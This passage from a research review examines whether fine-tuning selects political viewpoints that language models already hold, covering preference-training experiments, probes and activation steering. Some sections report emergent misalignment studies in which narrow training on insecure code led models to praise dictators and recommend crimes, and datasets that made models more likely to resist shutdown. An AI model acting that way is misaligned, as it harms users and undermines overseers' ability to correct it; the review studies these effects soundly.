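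The comparison in Graham and colleagues' experiment is uneven, so these results might not mean that fine-tuning added something the models lacked. The prompt contained five examples, while fine-tuning made four passes through 200. Under the mixture formula, five examples provide much less evidence about who is speaking, so if fine-tuning selects existing viewpoints, we would expect the prompt to produce a smaller shift in the same direction. The assistant's established manner can also weaken the prompt's effect, whereas fine-tuning can change that manner. A fairer test would put all 200 answers in the prompt.

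### When stances change during ordinary post-training

Most developers don't set out to train a political viewpoint. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked when models' stances changed during a more typical training sequence. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families with SFT on one of two general-purpose datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, while Alpaca consists of tasks and answers written by a language model. At regular intervals, the models answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

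Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of the increase came in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point but the supportive share by 15. These changes match the stances in the two datasets. In the samples that Bhatia and colleagues classified, 72.3% of WildChat's relevant answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

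Such a fast change fits selection, since a model that can already write neutrally only has to start doing so by default. But 9% of training on WildChat is a lot of text. Bhatia and colleagues saved the model every 500 steps, so they couldn't have detected a change before step 500, and by then the model had trained on at least 500 examples and probably many more. WildChat also contained plenty of neutral answers on the same topics, so the model could have learned to write neutrally from those.

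Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with three methods that learn from comparisons between a preferred and a rejected answer. These were PPO (a common algorithm for RLHF), DPO, and SimPO (a relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model with an earlier version of itself). With two popular datasets of such comparisons, the stances mostly stayed where SFT had put them. The researchers call the changes minimal, although SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the stability to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar stances and differ mainly in style.

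To test this explanation, they had a model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained the smallest Llama to prefer one side. This time the methods gave different results. When training favoured supportive answers on immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 53 points, SimPO by 15 and PPO by almost nothing. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. When training favoured opposition, which was rare in the model's answers after SFT, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it.

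DPO therefore strengthened a common stance more easily than a rare one, which is what we would expect if gradient descent were adjusting the weights of a mixture. But the common stance had become common through SFT, and Bhatia and colleagues leave open how much of it came from pretraining.

### Replacing one preference with another

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily further training could remove a preference. They started with eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats after SFT ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT could bring any of them back to 0.5 with a nearly even mixture of answers from the two sides. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they had started, and strongly partisan versions needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to reach 0.5. Using both DPO and GRPO preserved even more of the original preference. When DPO was followed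 by GRPO, no mixture could bring four of the eleven versions back to 0.5.

Despite this last result, those versions may still have held the other party's opinions, because GRPO can only reinforce answers that appear among its samples.

The researchers then tried to reverse the trained preferences in five ways. In the prompt, they either mentioned the other party's answer as someone's opinion or ordered the model to choose it. They also steered the model's activations towards the other party, halved the change that the last training stage had made to its weights, and trained it on the 40 opposing examples. The table gives the share of answers that switched from the favoured party's majority answer to the other party's, for versions of Llama trained in two stages.

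| Preference after first stage, then last | Opinion in prompt | Order in prompt | Steering | Last change halved | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, neutral | 21% | 58% | 30% | 7% | 27% |
| Republican, Republican | 0% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic, Democratic | 2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican, Democratic | 1% | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |
| Democratic, Republican | 2% | 6% | 23% | 48% | 35% |

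Prompting a partisan model to pick the other party's answer rarely worked, even though the prompt named the option. Training on forty examples changed far more answers. A model that can't print a requested number has lost the ability to follow that kind of prompt, so its failure to switch sides is poor evidence about which viewpoints it still represents.

When the two stages of fine-tuning favoured opposite parties, halving the weight change from the second stage brought back the first stage's preference in about half of the answers. The second stage therefore did not need to erase the first one's effects to reverse the answers. But this doesn't show that the model represented both viewpoints at once, with the second suppressing the first. The final weights are the earlier weights plus the second stage's change, so removing half of that change necessarily moves the model back towards its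 earlier state.

In the appendix, Liu and colleagues also trained the released chat versions of the three models, which had already been through their developers' post-training, on the same opinion data. After SFT, the chat models' average agreement with Democrats on the covered questions differed by only 0.02 from that of the models trained from base versions. The difference was larger after DPO and GRPO, especially when most of the training answers were Republican. The developers' training had evidently not made either party's answers hard to teach with SFT. But the data included 25 rewordings of every question, so SFT may teach the answers directly whether or not the model still has the viewpoint.

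### Preferences passed on without opinions

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues used the trained versions of Llama as teachers for three smaller models. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three standard tests, which covered common-sense reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics. They trained the smaller models on these answers, none of which were to survey questions, and then compared students whose teachers had opposite preferences.

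Students leaned towards their own teacher's group in every combination of test and student model, but the differences were small. On the covered questions, the two kinds of teacher differed in agreement by an average of 62.8 points, while their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the model. On the uncovered questions, the students differed by 1.0 to 3.8 points.

The students can't have learned the opinions from explicit statements, so something in the teachers' other answers must have affected them. In the common-sense test, the option numbers could again have been responsible. Depending on the teacher, between 13% and 95% of the answers were "1", although "1" was correct about half the time. The general knowledge test used letters, which the teachers chose at similar rates, and the mathematics answers were free text, but both still produced a difference. A habit of choosing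 certain numbers is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation. It is unclear whether the students acquired part of a political viewpoint or some other tendency that affects how they answer surveys.

### An invented ideology as a control

Liu et al., Chen et al. and Graham et al. all trained models on opinions from familiar sides of American politics. The models learned quickly and often generalised, as we would expect if fine-tuning selects viewpoints they already hold. But none of these experiments included a comparison with an ideology the models could not have known. If a model learned an invented ideology just as quickly and generalised from it just as well, the speed of learning would not be evidence of selection.

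A simple version of this control could use the 100 covered party questions from Liu and colleagues' experiment. For each question, a coin toss would decide whether to train one model on the Democratic or the Republican majority's answer, and the choice would stay the same in all 25 rewordings. These answers would represent a scrambled party, with a fixed position on every question but no familiar pattern across its positions. A second model would train on the real Democratic answers to the same questions, with the same balance of option numbers.

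A model that memorised each answer separately should learn both parties at the same rate. One that recognised Democrats should learn the real party faster, because the first few answers would help it predict the rest. For example, after ten questions it might give the next Democratic answer a probability of 80%. Its surprise would then be −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32 bits per question, which adds up to about 29 bits over the remaining 90 questions. On the scrambled party, it would still give each of the two possible answers a probability of 50%, which is 1 bit per question, or 90 bits in total. Donoway and colleagues' measure is designed to detect this kind of difference.

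The scrambled party tests whether a familiar combination of opinions helps, but each opinion is still familiar. For a stricter test, researchers could invent a country with its own disputes and factions, and write training answers from a principle that connects one faction's positions. They could then compare how many examples the model needs before it answers new questions as that faction would, and how many it needs for a real party. They would have to check that the invented faction didn't closely resemble a real one. If its supporters wanted lower taxes and fewer rules for business, a model could apply what it knows about conservatives, and the experiment would be measuring selection again.

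## When narrow training changes unrelated views

Graham and colleagues found that fine-tuning on economics can shift a model's answers on criminal justice, but this is not very surprising, because people argue about both subjects in the same partisan terms. The selection account also makes the bolder prediction that training a model on one trait should bring out a second trait that usually accompanies it in people, even when neither implies the other and the training data never mentions the second. The examples can't have taught the model that connection, so it most likely comes from pretraining. Marks and colleagues expect each training example to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer, including in other respects.

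A broad change in behaviour after narrow fine-tuning is not enough to show that the training selected a viewpoint the model already held. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts two explanations for such a change. On the "inference" account, the model treats the training examples as evidence about their author. On the "accumulation" account, the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. To support selection, an experiment has to show that the traits that changed are the ones that accompany the trained trait in human text.

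### Insecure code and old bird names

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf, the training set had 6,000 examples, and the harmful answers included praise for dictators and recommendations to commit crimes. Harmful answers made up 20% of samples on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that training on secure code did not produce it.

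The most informative control presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. It also disappeared when the user's prompt in each training example asked for insecure code. The mixture formula predicts this, since almost any persona would comply with such a request. The result is harder to explain with the accumulation account, because the model learns to write nearly the same code whether or not the user requests it.

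Nadaf's attempt to repeat the comparison gave a less clear result. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. Depending on the run, it gave them 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. The framing made a difference only to the first training step, which Nadaf analysed separately. In 69% of 75 prompt groups, a step on the insecure version favoured misaligned answers more than a step on the educational version did. But a step on ordinary chat favoured them even more than a step on insecure code did.

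Another of Nadaf's results fits the inference account better. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four fields, and broad misalignment increased by more than the fields' separate effects or the greater variety could explain. This fits the account because bad advice in four fields is stronger evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount in one field, which might come from ignorance of the subject.

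The size of the original effect is hard to explain with the strict mixture formula. After 6,000 examples, nearly all the weight should belong to whichever persona best predicts the flawed code. We would expect far more than the observed fifth of answers to be harmful if that persona were malicious, and hardly any if it were merely careless. That rate suggests something in between, such as a mixture of malicious, sarcastic and incompetent characters. The formula allows such a mixture at the start of training, but not so easily at the end.

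In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct only from 1876 to 1889. That answer fits the period of the bird names, which would be very unlikely if the training had only damaged the network's general abilities. The bird names and the number of states have no logical connection, but they appear in books from the same period.

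This is among the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can bring out a package learned in pretraining, though a historical period is not a political viewpoint. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists six datasets from the same paper, and the side effects it mentions include a pro-Israel slant, which is closer to a political viewpoint.

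Ye and colleagues also automated the search for such datasets. Their software produced sets of about 150 prompts and answers, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on each set, and kept 6,575 sets that made one of eight chosen behaviours more common. One of these behaviours was answering as if it were the 19th century. They then trained five other models from the Qwen and Llama families on the sets that had produced this behaviour, and 85% of those sets produced it in all five. Two companies pretrained these models separately, so the association probably comes from text, or at least a kind of text, that both used.

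A model may also pick up only part of the outlook in its training texts. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports on a Qwen model fine-tuned on historical astronomy texts that place the Earth at the centre of the universe. The share of its continuations that explained things in a premodern way rose from about 31% to 65%, while the share explicitly claiming that the Earth is at the centre rose from about 8% to between 14% and 16%. The training texts contained both, but the model explained things as the old astronomers did much more often than it stated their belief about the Earth.

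### A political prediction that failed

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, applied the same logic to politics. People in the American South are on average more conservative than people on the coasts, so a model trained to support Southern sports teams might become more conservative, and one trained to support coastal teams more liberal. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba, one on 99 examples supporting Southern teams and the other on 98 supporting coastal teams. Every example asked "What's your favorite sports team?" and gave just the name of a team as the answer. Each copy went through its examples four times.

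Terry had registered nine test questions in advance. Eight asked how much the model supported gay marriage, the immigration enforcement agency ICE, abortion, the right to bear arms, immigration, spending on social welfare, the Democratic Party and the Republican Party. The ninth asked how big a problem it considered climate change. The model had to answer each question with a digit from 0 to 9, and Terry recorded the probabilities of its five most likely answers.

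Before the sports training, the model put at least 95% of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions. Both trained versions spread their probability more widely, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. However, the two versions usually moved in similar ways, and neither shifted clearly to the left or right. Both gave more support to the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and to abortion, usually a liberal one.

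Some individual answers were extreme. The starting model was almost certain to give gay marriage a 9, but both trained versions occasionally gave it a 1. They also often gave ICE a 0, while the starting model gave it a 5. Terry selected some of these answers and asked the models to explain each one 50 times. The explanations sometimes supported the number and sometimes contradicted it. For example, the Southern version explained a 1 for gay marriage with "Marriage equality is a basic human right". The coastal version's explanations were more often incoherent, such as one that brought up taco ingredients to explain its support for abortion.

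Terry offers two explanations that have nothing to do with regional politics. The first is that both versions may have learned to state opinions, because all the training examples state a preference without hesitation. The starting model usually denied having personal opinions, even when it justified a score it had just given. A model that had been giving ICE a neutral 5 would then have to give a higher or lower score. This explanation works less well for gay marriage, which the starting model had already given the highest possible score. The second explanation is that training made the models less coherent, and some of their new opinions were noise.

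Ye and colleagues found something similar in their much larger collection of datasets. Of the 64 they examined with human readers, 67% made the model more likely to resist being shut down, including many they had built to produce a different behaviour. They believe that fine-tuning made the model more likely to answer questions about shutdown instead of responding with disclaimers. In both experiments, part of the apparent change in attitude may come from the model no longer avoiding the questions.

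The failure still counts against the selection account, since Terry stated the expected direction beforehand and the models did not move that way. But the design was a rather weak test of the account. Many Southern fans are liberal, so even a model that fully adopted the outlook of a typical Southern fan might not differ much from the coastal model. If 55% of Southern fans and 40% of coastal fans supported some policy, the two models should differ by only 15 percentage points on it. Each training set also gives about a hundred different answers to the same question, as a crowd of fans would, rather than one person with a consistent outlook. The two sets may also have shared some teams, since several Southern states have a coast and Terry doesn't specify how the coastal set treated them.

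The result would have been easier to interpret if Terry had also trained a third copy of the model on favourite colours or on teams from all over the country. Its answers would have shown how much of the change came from learning to state any preference. Subtracting that amount might have revealed a small regional difference, or confirmed that there was none.

### How far a trained trait spreads

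*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* measures how much a trait spreads as the trained behaviour becomes more common, whereas the experiments above mostly show whether it spreads. The study took five already tuned models and fine-tuned them further to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user. Two were Qwen models, and the others came from the Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families. For unsafe advice, the training questions were about medicine or extreme sports, and the test questions also covered subjects such as cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity.

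The rates in two subjects don't follow a straight line directly, but they nearly do after a conversion called the probit. This replaces each rate with a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The relation is then

position outside the training subject = α + β × position inside it

where β is the slope, and both numbers are specific to a pair of subjects. When training could change all layers, the line fitted at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 pairs shown in the main results, even with all five models pooled.

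The slope also depended on whether training changed early or late layers. From medicine to home repairs, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. For illustration, suppose that α is −0.5 in both cases and that unsafe medical answers rise from 50% to 84%. Unsafe answers about home repairs would then rise from 31% to 55% with the early layers and from 31% to 45% with the late ones. Other settings, such as how strongly training penalised large weights, mostly moved a model along the same line. They reduced the spread only by making the model learn less in the training subject too.

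There are exceptions. Flattery spread almost completely to new subjects, whichever layers changed. For the spread of unsafe advice from extreme sports to medicine, OLMo's slope was only 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. A line fitted to four of the models typically explained 94% of the variation in the fifth for flattery, but 67% for unsafe advice.

If different model families had learned similar packages of views from similar text, we would expect them to share a line. But the shared line doesn't establish where the packages came from, because researchers have to measure a pair of subjects before they can use the line to predict anything about that pair. A political version of the study could test whether the packages come from human opinion. Researchers could train models to different degrees on gun control, measure the slopes for climate policy, taxes and immigration,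 and compare them with how strongly people's opinions on each subject correlate with their opinions on gun control in surveys. If the packages do come from human opinion, the subjects with the strongest correlations should have the steepest slopes.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose a rival explanation for how far traits spread, based on how close a prompt's activation is to those of the training prompts. Before training several tuned models on harmful data, they calculated each model's average activation for the prompts in that data, then measured the distance from this average to the activation for each of 822 test prompts. After training, the models gave more harmful answers to the prompts that had been closer to the average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73,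 compared with −0.07 before training. The −0.73 may somewhat overstate the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer that gave the strongest correlation for each model.

Li and colleagues also compared training with prompting. Models trained on insecure code became more harmful mainly on prompts close to the training data, and the correlation between distance and the increase in harm averaged −0.75 across four models. When they told the original models to be evil, the correlation was only −0.08, and when they put eight examples of evil answers in the prompt, it was +0.43. They conclude that the training does not give a model a general evil persona. The data's format also mattered. When they rewrote conversational datasets as code and the insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell in every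 case, by about half on average.

These results are good evidence against a complete switch of persona, but weaker evidence against the local persona that Zhao and colleagues proposed, which is tied to certain kinds of prompts. Distance can also predict which answers will change without predicting the new answers. It might explain why training on bird names affected the answer to a question about American states, but not why that answer was 38.

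Narrow training may affect some unrelated questions more than others because of what the model learned in pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations for the test prompts could predict its alignment scores after narrow training, even when the activations came from the model before any fine-tuning. That would fit the view that fine-tuning selects viewpoints a model already holds, though the model may group questions by format and wording as well as by the people who hold a view.

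It also matters whose words the training data contains. Researchers have linked emergent misalignment to internal features for toxic or deceptive personas. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written documents related to such features. The documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. One possible reason is that an unpleasant answer to a user is evidence about the Assistant, unlike a document by an unpleasant author. Documents that describe an assistant can still change a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model was trained on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although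 it had seen no examples of Pangolin's German. Vetter and colleagues mention other explanations for their result, including the phrasing typical of model-written text.

### The charge that the theory fits any result

Such explanations are easy to come up with after seeing the results. In the online discussion of the persona selection model, one commenter argued that its supporters could have explained the opposite of most of their evidence equally well. If training on insecure code had not made models malicious, supporters could have said that most people who write insecure code are well-meaning programmers who know little about security, so a model that imitated them would stay friendly. The commenter thought that surprising predictions would be worth much more than explanations of known results.

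One of the essay's authors replied that the flaws in the training data don't look like ordinary mistakes. The model had to fill in a few missing lines of a program, and those lines always contained a vulnerability. The author estimated that in about a sixth of the examples, the code gave every user of a computer full access to a file, though nobody had asked for this. The commenter answered that programmers do this to make error messages go away, and that because careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, a model should assign a high probability to harmless intent even when the code is suspicious. The essay's author responded that the theory only requires malicious behaviour to become more common than it was before training.

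In an invented example, 1% of programmers are malicious and the rest are careless. Malicious programmers write a certain flaw in 90% of tasks, and careless ones in 10%. After one flawed answer, the probability that the programmer is malicious rises from 1% to about 8%. After three flawed answers in a row, it is about 88%. The large number of careless programmers therefore matters only when there are few examples, and 6,000 would easily outweigh it. If training didn't make the model more malicious, that would fit the theory only if careless programmers wrote these flaws about as often as malicious ones do, which could be checked in real code. But the theory doesn't specify how much evidence gradient descent extracts from each example, so it can predict the direction of the change much better than its size.

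The author considered the bird names a stronger case. Outdated bird names are clearly more typical of someone in the 19th century than of someone today, so it would have been hard to claim a success for the theory if a model had learned the names but kept its modern outlook. The commenter largely accepted this. The only remaining objection was that many people today might use archaic bird names for fun, perhaps in some obscure corner of the internet, and the commenter admitted that this was a stretch. The author added that emergent misalignment had persuaded many people who previously doubted the persona view, so they had not simply looked for evidence to fit it. The commenter thought this did not rule out hindsight, because the opposite result might also have persuaded the same people.

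Registering a prediction before training would settle that part of the argument. Terry did this for the test questions and the expected direction, so the outcome could count against the theory. A stronger prediction would also include the expected size of the change and how small a change would count as a failure. For a political package, researchers could calculate both from surveys of people who hold the trained view. They should do this before looking at the trained model, because otherwise they could always find a description of the speaker that fits the model's answers, such as a Southerner, a sports fan or someone with strong opinions.

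The prediction would also have to specify the format of the training examples, which layers training can change, and when in training the model is tested. The timing matters because a side effect can shrink or reverse as training continues, even under the simple mixture formula. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times, because Ye and colleagues found that some of their datasets did not produce the same side effect a second time. Researchers would also need to measure how willing the starting model is to state opinions, and to train a comparison model to state opinions unrelated to the package.

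The most useful test questions would be those for which the two accounts predict different results. For example, people's opinions on gun control correlate with their opinions on climate policy, a distant subject, while the parties agree on the answer to a question about how guns work. If the persona account is right, training a model on gun control should change its answers on climate policy more than its answer to the question about guns. If Li and colleagues are right, the answer about guns should change more, since that question is closer to the training data.

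The prediction should also be one that could easily be wrong. Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to read their datasets and pick the side effect of each from eight possibilities. The researchers picked one that occurred in 63% of cases, but guessing would have been right 50% of the time because most datasets had several side effects. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 86%, but much of its advantage came from answering that the fine-tuned model would resist being shut down, which was true of two thirds of the datasets. When the only correct answer was the behaviour the dataset was designed to produce, the researchers scored 21%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, and guessing would have scored 12.5%. Ye and colleagues had searched for surprising cases, so these scores probably underestimate how predictable the effects of ordinary training data are. Side effects that automated readers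 could predict were also more likely to appear in all five other models (84%, compared with 53% for those that none of the readers predicted). We would expect this if the predictable ones depend on associations that many models learn from the same kinds of text.

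## Finding political viewpoints inside a network

Surveys and fine-tuning experiments mostly measure what a model writes, so they can miss a viewpoint that the model represents but doesn't express. Anyone with the model's weights can also look for the viewpoint in its activations, using a probe to find a political direction and steering to test whether that direction affects what the model writes.

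### Training a probe

The method needs texts with known political labels. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023, each labelled with its author's party. Tam ran them through the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activation of each tweet's last token at every layer. In a model like Llama, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole tweet.

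At each layer, Tam fitted a logistic classifier. If h is the activation for a tweet, the classifier estimates

P(Republican) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h·ω + b)))

Here ω is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. To compute h·ω, multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the results. Training adjusts ω and b until Republican tweets tend to get high probabilities and Democratic tweets low ones. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. With ω scaled to a length of one, h·ω gives a score for any text, and positive scores are on the Republican side.

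The usual measure of such a probe is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, had passed 0.92 by layer 14, and rose only slightly after that. At layer 18 it was 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests a probe only on tweets it did not train on.

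A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one. At layer 18, this gave an AUC of only 0.715. The trained probe also uses a single direction, so its higher score shows only that it found a better direction. It doesn't support Tam's suggestion that the difference of averages scored lower because the model represents partisanship in several dimensions.

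The best direction for reading a property from an activation is not always the best one for changing it. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The second measures how angry a tweet is, and the first is the same anger score plus 1 if the author is a Republican or minus 1 if the author is a Democrat. If both parties are equally angry on average, their average activations differ only in the first number, where variation in anger obscures the party. A trained probe can subtract the second number from the first and recover the party exactly. However, adding the probe's direction to an activation would raise the first number and lower the second, making the tweet look both more Republican and less angry.

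When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. This accuracy can't be compared directly with the probe's 0.945, which is an AUC. A model that identified the party with certainty for 28.8% of the tweets and answered at random on the rest would also be right 64.4% of the time, and its AUC would be about 0.75. The gap between 0.75 and 0.945 may mean, as Tam argues, that the model represents more about party than its answers show. But the probe also had the advantage of training on many thousands of labelled tweets, while the model was given only the question.

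### Changing the direction while the model writes

To remove a direction from an activation, researchers subtract the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·ω)ω

To steer the model, they push the activation further along the direction:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ω

The length of the activation is ‖h‖, and α sets the size of the push as a share of that length. Here, a positive α steers to the right and a negative α to the left. For example, if an activation has a length of 10 and a score of 0.5, removal brings the score to 0, while steering with α = 0.2 raises it to 2.5. If ordinary tweets score between −1 and 1, the steered activation is well outside their range.

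Tam intervened at layer 18, where the direction is stable and enough layers remain to process the change. The pushes were 15% to 30% of the activation's length. The 150 test prompts were mostly unfinished sentences about contested issues. The table summarises the five continuations that Tam prints in most detail.

| Prompt | Direction removed | Steered left | Steered right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | "be a step back for patient care" | give every American comprehensive insurance | "be a nightmare for taxpayers" |
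| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | help low-paid workers but might cost jobs | raise the earnings of about 41 million workers | cost the average family about $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would | cause a public health crisis | be "reckless", according to a Democratic senator | raise costs for people who are already ill |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | "a disaster for American democracy" | a "grave threat" to democracy, according to Barack Obama | "a power grab by Trump", though a larger court would be constitutional |
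| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate | the progressive wing of the Democratic Party | "the radical left" |

Steering worked as expected for Medicare, the minimum wage and Sanders. On Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, the model opposed repeal whichever way Tam steered it. On adding judges to the Supreme Court, an idea supported mostly by Democrats, the model was opposed when steered left and gave a partial defence when steered right. Tam calls the changes across all 150 prompts systematic and predictable, but does not report how many answers moved in the intended direction.

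The steered model also invented quotations and attributed them to real people, usually people whose politics fit the quotation, but Tam could not trace any of the quotations to them. When asked what the American Dream means today, the model steered left wrote a blurb for a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, who writes about racism in America, and the model steered right described an episode of a conservative podcast. The model's advice on where to live changed from Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle to Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa, while its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed. These results look more like a change of speaker than a change of opinion on a list of issues, which fits the idea that fine-tuning selects viewpoints the model already holds.

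Removing the direction was less successful. The answer about Sanders became a plain biography, but the one about Medicare was conservative, even though in *The Neutral Mask* the same model had described the policy neutrally without any intervention. Tam considers whether the surviving leans may be spread throughout the model's weights, whether they may lie along other directions that the probe missed, or whether later layers may rebuild what the intervention removed at layer 18.

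The experiment lacks an important control, which is to push activations equally far in random directions. A push of up to 30% of an activation's length could disturb the model in ways unrelated to politics. If random pushes also produced invented quotations, this disturbance would explain them better than partisanship. Removing the political direction was enough to make the model invent a newspaper byline for its answer about the Supreme Court, so at least some of the fabrication doesn't depend on steering towards either party.

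### Politicians, news outlets and other languages

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a political direction in the models' activations without using any political text. They asked three tuned models for statements by 552 politicians, one politician at a time. The politicians were the president and everyone who served in Congress from 2019 to 2021. The prompt contained little besides the name, so any political information in the activations had to come from what the model had learned about that person.

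They trained their probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component within a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads had 1,024 probes. For politicians left out of the training, the ranking from each model's best probe had a correlation of 0.85 or 0.86 with the actual ranking. Probes that could fit curves did no better overall, so a straight line seems to capture most of what the heads contain about the score.

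Much of this correlation could come from party alone. If two equally large parties don't overlap on the scale, a probe that separated them perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would reach a correlation of 0.75. Reaching 0.85 would require a correlation of only 0.4 within each party. The result is good evidence that the models represent party, but weaker evidence that they represent finer differences in ideology.

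The probes also predicted the political slant of news outlets, which were not in their training data. Kim and colleagues asked the models for statements from 400 American news outlets and compared the average prediction of the 32 best heads with human analysts' ratings of each outlet's slant. The correlation was between 0.72 and 0.80, depending on the model. The probes must therefore have found a direction that does more than identify members of Congress.

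They then used the same directions to steer the models as the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, and had GPT-4o rate the slant of the essays on a seven-point scale. Its ratings closely matched those of a politically balanced group of ten people on a sample of the essays. The correlation between steering strength and essay slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for Mistral and Vicuna. It was strongest for immigration and abortion, and weaker for free speech and trust in science. Steering also worked when the topic was a 2023 strike by American car workers, which took place after Llama 2's pretraining cutoff, so a model can apply a familiar viewpoint to a new dispute.

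*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that directions found with English texts also shifted Llama 3.1 8B's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so the directions don't depend only on English vocabulary.

### More than one political dimension

A single left-right scale can merge opinions that don't always go together. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) mention France's National Front, which is commonly described as far right but supports some left-leaning economic policies. They looked for four directions instead of one: from equality to free markets in economics, from a global to a national outlook in foreign affairs, from liberty to authority in civil matters, and from progress to tradition in society.

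They had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the events in 970 news headlines. In Llama 3 8B, a difference of averages correctly classified 92% of the held-out statements, compared with 96% for a trained probe. That gap is much smaller than the one Tam found. One likely reason is that each left-leaning statement has a right-leaning counterpart about the same event, so the subject matter cancels out when the averages are subtracted. It cancels less well in tweets from Congress, because Republicans and Democrats often tweet about different things.

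Hu and colleagues found that some directions overlapped misleadingly in early layers. They measured the overlap with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. At layer 8, the directions towards economic equality and towards civil authority had a similarity of 0.85, although the first is supposed to be left-wing and the second right-wing. By layer 28, the similarity was −0.17. The recombination account requires some separation of this kind, so that fine-tuning can move a model to the left on economics and to the right on civil liberties.

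Hu and colleagues also trained a probe on the general distinction between left and right. It did well on new statements that GPT-4o had written in the same way as the training statements, but less well on statements from a political quiz and a website about media bias, where the four specialised probes remained accurate. The quiz was not a fully independent test, since Hu and colleagues had also used it to define the four dimensions. The general probe's results still show that a probe can be accurate on text from one source and less accurate on text from another.

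### How a persona rearranges concepts

All of these studies treat a viewpoint as a position along a fixed direction. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether adopting a viewpoint also changes how the model's concepts relate to one another. They told eight tuned models to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican", and recorded the activations for 9,493 common words under each instruction. They also built 33 scales between opposites, such as good and bad or soft and hard, each by averaging the differences between the words in ten pairs.

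In Llama 3.1 8B with no instruction, a word's position between liberal and conservative was unrelated to its position between good and bad (a correlation of 0.02). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal instruction (0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" under the conservative one (0.79). This could be a direct effect of the instruction, which assigns the model a side. But relations that the instruction doesn't mention also changed. "Collective" aligned with "strong" and "successful" for the liberal persona and was almost unrelated to either for the conservative one, while "hard" aligned with "good" only for the conservative persona.

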